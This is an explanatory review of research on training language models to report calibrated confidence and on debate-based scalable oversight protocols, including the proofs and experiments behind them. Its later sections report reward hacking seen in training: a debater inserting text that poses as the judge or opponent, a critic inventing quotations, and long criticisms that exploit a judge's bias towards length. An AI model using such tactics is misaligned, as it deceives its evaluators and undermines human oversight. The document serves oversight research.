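Bani-Harouni and colleagues reduced the calibration error of Llama-3-8B on trivia questions from 0.346 to 0.023. The error also fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical questions, which weren't part of the training, but stayed at about 0.29 on common-sense questions.

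Forecasting is simpler because the model can't choose which event to predict, so no correctness reward is needed. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about real events and tested it on 965 others. Training on the Brier score lowered the average squared error from 0.186 to 0.165 and the calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057. Training on the logarithmic score gave almost the same squared error and a calibration error of 0.043. Honest forecasts are optimal under both rules, so the incentives alone don't explain the difference in calibration. It may be partly chance, since the main comparison used one training run per rule.

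### How small a gap training closed

On HotpotQA, the payment lost to miscalibration fell from at least 0.28 to about 0.001. The 0.001 may be mostly measurement noise. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) shows that the usual estimate of calibration error is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because the share of correct answers in each bin varies by chance. With 1,000 test questions spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would typically have a measured error of about 0.03, the same as the trained model's.

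However, these test questions came with all the relevant paragraphs, while many training questions lacked some. On 500 new questions like those used in training, the calibration error was 0.08, which is more than chance would usually produce and corresponds to a loss of about 0.006. On new Big-Math problems, the error was 0.05, a loss of 0.0025. Training therefore seems to have narrowed the gap to a few thousandths of the full reward on the kinds of questions it used.

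That covers only the loss that calibration error measures. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 30 per cent chance on the rest. If it always states 60 per cent, its calibration error is zero and its average reward is 0.36. Stating the true chance for each question would raise its average reward to 0.45.

Training left a larger gap of this kind in mathematics. Damani and colleagues trained a second model, first on 500 examples with detailed comments on what might be wrong, written mostly by another model, DeepSeek-R1, and then with the same kind of reward. Its average reward per answer was about 0.025 higher than the first model's. The squared calibration errors differ by only about 0.004, so most of the gain came from better separating right answers from wrong ones. The first model did not gain this extra reward in training, even though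 it was several times larger than the remaining calibration loss.

### Other causes of the remaining loss

The loss on unfamiliar questions is often at least ten times as large as on familiar ones, but the model never received those penalties in training. Its poor calibration on unfamiliar questions is therefore not mainly due to a small penalty.

The HotpotQA model's errors on other question sets suggest that it learned a typical level of confidence and used it there too. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it got 12 per cent right with a calibration error of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA it got 91 per cent right with an error of 0.30. If it was mostly overconfident on SimpleQA and mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46 per cent on the first and 61 per cent on the second, a difference of only about 15 percentage points, compared with 79 for accuracy.

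The grader also changed. In the HotpotQA training, an answer had to match the reference answer exactly, while a language model judged the answers on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA. A model rewarded by the Brier score learns to predict whether its answer will pass, so it learns to state lower confidence when trained with a strict grader than with a lenient one. The strict grading in training may have contributed to the low confidence on CommonsenseQA, but it can't explain the high confidence on SimpleQA.

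The amount of data probably matters less for errors that many questions share. Responses that give the same answer to a question are all right or all wrong, which cancels much of the noise, as shared tests did for rival counts. In the best case, the signal for correcting an error of 0.03 matches the noise after about 1,000 questions. Errors limited to a rare kind of question are much harder to correct.

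Limited model capacity doesn't fully explain the remaining error either. Training by Bani-Harouni and colleagues reduced the calibration error of Qwen2.5-3B from 0.533 to 0.148, while a simple classifier that read the model's internal states reached 0.019. The trained model's confidences still separated right from wrong answers better than the classifier's did, but they were at the wrong level, which a simple adjustment might correct.

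The training method can also bias forecasts. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that GRPO produces overconfident forecasts when it divides rewards by their standard deviation. As a simplified case, suppose a group of forecasts for one event all lie close to q. If the event happens, the change in reward from raising q slightly and the standard deviation of the rewards are both proportional to 1 − q. If it doesn't happen, both are proportional to q. The division cancels these factors, so each outcome pushes the forecast up or down by the same amount, whatever q is. If the event has a 60 per cent chance, the forecast is pushed up more often than down and drifts towards 100 per cent. Damani, Turtel, Tan and their colleagues all left out the division, so this bias can't explain their remaining errors.

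Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, blame a conflict between accuracy and calibration. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, lowering an overconfident model's confidence can also make right answers less likely. The p² formula doesn't rule this out, because it describes the best final behaviour, not the steps towards it. Ma and colleagues therefore apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. On five mathematics benchmarks, their version of Qwen3-8B was 4.3 per cent more accurate than one trained on the combined reward.

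Ma and colleagues also reward confidence for matching the share of right answers in a group of responses, which is less noisy than a single outcome. But this share measures how often the model gets the question right, not whether a particular answer is right. If 12 of 16 responses are right, the share is 75 per cent for all 16, including the four wrong ones. They combine the share with each answer's own result, which keeps some of the difference between right and wrong answers.

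## Debate between models

A grader that looks only at an answer can judge it only by the flaws it notices. In a debate, a second model looks for mistakes in the answer and argues with the model that gave it, and a judge (a person or a weaker model) decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to check. The verdict determines the rewards, so training pushes each debater towards whatever wins.

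Suppose two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and the winner receives 1 and the loser 0. If the honest side wins with probability w, it expects w and the liar expects 1 − w, so honesty leads by

w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1.

The reward gap between the honest and dishonest debaters is 0.5 when the judge picks the honest side 75 per cent of the time, and zero when the judge picks at random. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines judge accuracy as the share of correct verdicts when a debater faces its own copy.

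The formula gives the reward gap only if the debaters are equally skilled. Suppose a strong debater beats a weak one 90 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 70 per cent of the time when arguing for a lie. When it is honest, its win rate is 80 percentage points higher than its opponent's, but lying lowers its own win rate by only 20 points. Training responds to the 20-point drop.

In many experiments, one model proposes an answer, the other criticises it, and a judge decides whether to pass it. If the judge passes right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, the proposer's gap is t − f. The formula is the same with an automatic grader, but here the judge hears the critic before deciding.

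### Flaws that nobody can find

If an argument is too long for the judge to check, the debaters, Alice and Bob, can break it up. Alice answers the question and supports her answer with q subclaims. Bob picks one that he thinks is false, Alice splits it the same way, and after d rounds the judge checks a single small claim. If Bob can always find a false subclaim when Alice lies, a lying Alice always loses and the gap is 1.

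But Bob may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of a large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor would take far too long. Alice says it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into q ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Only one of these claims is false, and Bob has to guess which. He picks the false claim in all d rounds with probability 1/qᵈ, so with q = 9 and d = 3 the gap falls from 1 to 1/729.

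The debaters can avoid this problem by writing out the whole argument. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a protocol of this kind for computations that use random bits. One debater states the probability of each new bit, and the other either accepts the statement or stops the debate. If the debate stops, the judge rules on that statement alone. The judge does little work, but the debaters have to go through the computation step by step.

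### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras still split the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice, the prover, looks for mistakes in his estimates.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is "yes". The protocol draws a random answer with that probability and pays Alice a small amount if it matches hers.
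2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. The protocol draws answers to the subclaims with these probabilities and works out whether the original claim follows from them.
4. If the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she receives the difference, multiplied by a factor for that round. If it differs in the other direction, she pays.
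5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it. At the end, a person judges one small claim, and the difference between this judgment and Bob's estimate sets the last payment.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The payments grow by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. In a ρ-stable argument, if Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρε.

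Suppose a claim counts as true if most of nine papers support it, and six do. Overturning it would require at least two of the six to be wrong. If Bob doubts a random pair of the six half the time, the conclusion fails half the time, but each of the six has only a 1/6 chance of being wrong. An error of 1/6 in each paper can therefore become an error of 1/2 in the conclusion, so ρ is 3. If only five papers supported the claim, a single mistake would overturn it and ρ would be 5.

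With one round of splitting and ρ = 3, the three payments are at most 1/9, 1/3 and 1. Suppose the claim is true and Bob says 50 per cent when he should say 100. This saves him an average of 0.056 on the first payment. If he then gives honest probabilities for the papers, the claim comes out true, and he pays 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.167 for the inconsistency, three times what he saved. If he doubts the papers as described above, his numbers are consistent, but Alice picks one of the six papers, the judge confirms it, and he pays 1/6, the same amount.

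An honest Alice therefore receives only the first and smallest payment, 1/9, against an honest Bob. The larger payments are meant to deter Bob from giving bad estimates. If Alice lies and Bob knows the truth, she receives nothing, so the gap is 1/9.

### What the theorem guarantees

According to a 2026 revision of the proof, an honest Alice expects at least 1/ρ^(d+1) with d rounds of splitting, whatever Bob does. This requires that she can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and that the argument is ρ-stable.

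A dishonest Alice may use unstable arguments and subclaims that nobody can settle. For any strategy she chooses, there is still an estimator that limits her average payment to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as Bob's computing power allows. Always lying therefore costs her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) − η.

For this, Bob only needs probabilities that Alice can't expect to profit from betting against, not the truth. In the prime-number example with nine ranges, he can assign probability 8/9 to each claim that a range contains no factor. If Alice picks a range and bets that this probability is too low, she gains 1/9 with probability 8/9 and loses 8/9 with probability 1/9, so her expected gain is zero.

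The number of subclaims, q, doesn't appear in the gap, but it matters in two ways. First, if every subclaim has to be true for the conclusion to hold, ρ equals q. Second, the bound on Bob's computing effort contains the factor 2^(3q)/η². With nine subclaims, 2^(3q) is about 134 million, so the protocol needs a small, fixed number of subclaims per round.

Demanding more accuracy shrinks the differences in average payment that training must detect, although a lie on a single question still reduces the payment by the same amount. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice gets fewer than 5ε of the questions wrong if neither player could gain as much as η = ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy. The two conditions on honest arguments may each fail on a share ε of questions. With ρ = 3 and three rounds, the gap is 1/81, so an error rate below 5 per cent requires training that detects differences of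 about 0.0001. Halving the permitted error rate quadruples the bound on Bob's effort.

The gap is constant if ρ and the number of rounds are fixed. Usually the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the input length, so the gap is noticeable but not constant. With nine subclaims per claim and six rounds, the full argument has 531,441 small claims. Guessing a path through it gives a gap of 1/531,441, while prover-estimator debate with ρ = 3 gives 1/2,187. Payments in that debate range from about −1.5 to 1.5, so its gap per unit of budget is roughly 1/6,600.

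Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a positive gap isn't enough for efficient training. Under guessing, about qᵈ debates pass before Bob catches a flaw. They estimate the corresponding number for their protocol at about ρᵈ, though noise in the payments could raise it.

### A simpler debate with the largest possible gap

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol in which Alice states an answer to every subclaim. Bob first checks how sensitive her argument is, and she loses at once if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. For example, if Alice says that six of nine papers support a claim, he picks one of the six with equal probability. If the claim is false, Alice has misdescribed at least two of the six, so he picks a false subclaim at least a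 third of the time.

A person judges the last subclaim. An honest Alice always wins if she has an argument within the limit, and a liar loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If the reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the gap in expected reward is also at least 1/ρᵈ.

| Papers said to support the claim, out of nine | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Gap after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
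| 9 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.008 |

This closely resembles the path protocol for circuits, with Bob choosing the random path. Unlike the theorem for prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds for each question separately, and Bob's strategy is the same whatever Alice does. Li, Xun and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions. Suppose every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the small claims are all different. Then, for any protocol that uses m human judgments, there is a false case whose probability of acceptance is within m/ρᵈ of the true case's, where d is the number of rounds in the debate. A single debate reaches this limit with one judgment. With ρ = 3 and three rounds, a gap of 1/2 requires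 at least 14 judgments, and 19 debates are enough if Alice receives the payment only when she wins all of them.

The limit on sensitivity excludes many correct arguments. A mathematical proof with 50 essential steps fails if any of them is wrong, so ρ is 50 and an honest Alice may lose before Bob picks anything. These theorems also assume that the final judgment is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites work by Voudouris and co-authors showing that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win.

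### One prover and no opponent

Debate needs two models of similar ability and a reason for one of them to be truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) avoids both assumptions by returning to a single prover. It treats human judgment as an oracle that the verifier can consult but not look inside. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already shown that some computations have no efficient proof of this kind, because the result can depend on every oracle answer.

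Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore consider robust computations, whose result stays the same even if up to a share ε of the oracle's answers change. To change the result, a dishonest prover must falsify more than that share of the answers. If ε is 1 per cent, a random sample of 300 answers would then contain a wrong one about 95 per cent of the time. Their protocol is more complicated than this spot check because the verifier must also make sure that the prover asked the oracle the right questions, and some questions depend on earlier answers. With d levels of dependence, the number of human judgments is around d/ε, multiplied by logarithmic factors and a factor for the desired security.

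The paper's protocol has no payments and therefore no reward gap, but its verifier accepts true claims and rejects false ones with high probability. A robust computation stays robust when its output is reversed, so the prover can prove a "no" as well as a "yes". Paying 1 for an accepted proof and nothing otherwise would therefore give a constant gap, as with the earlier classical proofs of both answers. This gap can be close to 1 however long the computation is.

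The disadvantage is that the prover and verifier must fix the whole computation in advance, while debaters can split up a question as they go. A second protocol drops the robustness requirement and needs only one query, but it works only if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial and the prover has limited computing power. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) aims to make single-prover proofs more efficient by letting the verifier rewind the model, which is possible because the verifier controls the model's execution.

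### Gaps measured with fixed debaters

Experiments on debate have mostly reported the judge's accuracy, but an accurate judge, like an accurate grader, can have a reward gap of zero. If a model chooses the right answer 90 per cent of the time, a judge who always believes it is also right 90 per cent of the time, yet the model would earn the same reward by lying.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) use this example to argue for a different measure, the agent score difference. They run each protocol twice on the same question, once with the model arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one, and subtract the second score from the first. Each score is a Brier score for the judge's stated probabilities. The scale has width 2, so half the difference is the gap per unit of budget.

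One experiment tested five versions of agents, built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, on 100 grade-school math problems. Some agents had a calculator. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a weaker model without a calculator.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Gap per unit of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Judge decides without hearing an argument | 1.235 | 0.62 |
| One model argues for its answer | 1.229 | 0.61 |
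| One model argues and the judge asks questions | 0.283 to 0.367 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Two models debate | 1.366 to 1.423 | 0.68 to 0.71 |

Debate had the largest gap, but most of it came from the judge's prior knowledge. When both debaters speak at once, half the score difference equals 2P − 1, where P is the average probability the judge assigns to the right answer. The best debate raised P from about 0.81 to 0.86. Questioning a single model gave much worse results than consulting no model, apparently because the model persuaded the judge of wrong answers.

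*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a strong debater and a weaker judge on harder questions, taken from programming contests and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. One copy of the debater proposed an answer, and another, the critic, said whether it agreed. In three pairings, adding the critic lowered the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. The share of right answers that the judge rejected hardly changed, so the critic raised t − f by roughly 0.07 to 0.10.

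The other two pairings showed no measurable benefit. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked fewer answers itself after reading the criticism. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings.

### Debaters trained to win

In all of these measurements, the liar was a model that had been told to lie or had made a mistake. Because the reward gap depends on the lie that earns the highest reward, measuring it with a fixed liar gives only an upper limit on the gap for a given honest debater. If the judge accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of a model's ordinary mistakes, the measured gap is 0.6. If training then produces a style of wrong answer that the judge accepts 85 per cent of the time, the gap falls to −0.05. Honest debaters may improve too, so we can't tell from the win rate before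 training which side training will help more.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained two debaters against a fixed judge. One debater, Alice, solved difficult mathematics problems, and the other, Bob, criticised her solutions within a limit of 50 to 150 words. The same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both roles, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest.

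| Reward in training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Match with the correct answer | 77.3% |

The critic mattered more later in training. Without one, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that posed as the judge or as Bob, and these appeared in about 90 per cent of solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete. Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between verdicts and correct answers, which has the same sign as t − f and is zero when t − f is zero. The correlation fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

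Bob receives more reward when the judge rejects Alice's solution, even if it is right, so conceding that a solution is correct usually lowers his reward. When one version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, he often did so early in training but rarely by the end. The game rewards Alice for honesty only if false criticism persuades the judge less often than true criticism.

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer, and he won on almost every problem, even with false criticisms, because the judge favoured long texts. If Bob always wins, t and f are both 0 and Alice has no reason to prefer a right answer. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Their word limits prevented this here but also stop Bob from explaining subtle errors properly.

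Untrained debaters are also a poor guide to the value of rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues found that leaving rebuttals out made no measurable difference, and Kenton and colleagues found the same with their normal judge. But when they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the trained Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solutions, and letting Alice reply improved both the verdicts and her accuracy.

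Training can also make a dishonest debater more honest. When Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Right answers evidently received more reward than the wrong ones she gave at first. This result is encouraging, but a model told to lie is easier to correct than one that learned to lie because lying was rewarded.

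Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to try to train prover-estimator debate itself. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long texts. The prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero, its behaviour hardly changed, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's incentives don't translate into something models can learn through gradient training.

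The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. In the main runs, the prover received at most about 20 updates. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, so the theorem's conditions didn't hold. Larger models might have met those conditions.

Kenton and colleagues found a more specific obstacle to learning honesty. They trained Bob on correct answers, and he learned to say accurately whether a solution was right when that was his only task. He improved only slowly when he instead had to convince the judge of the same verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were noisy.
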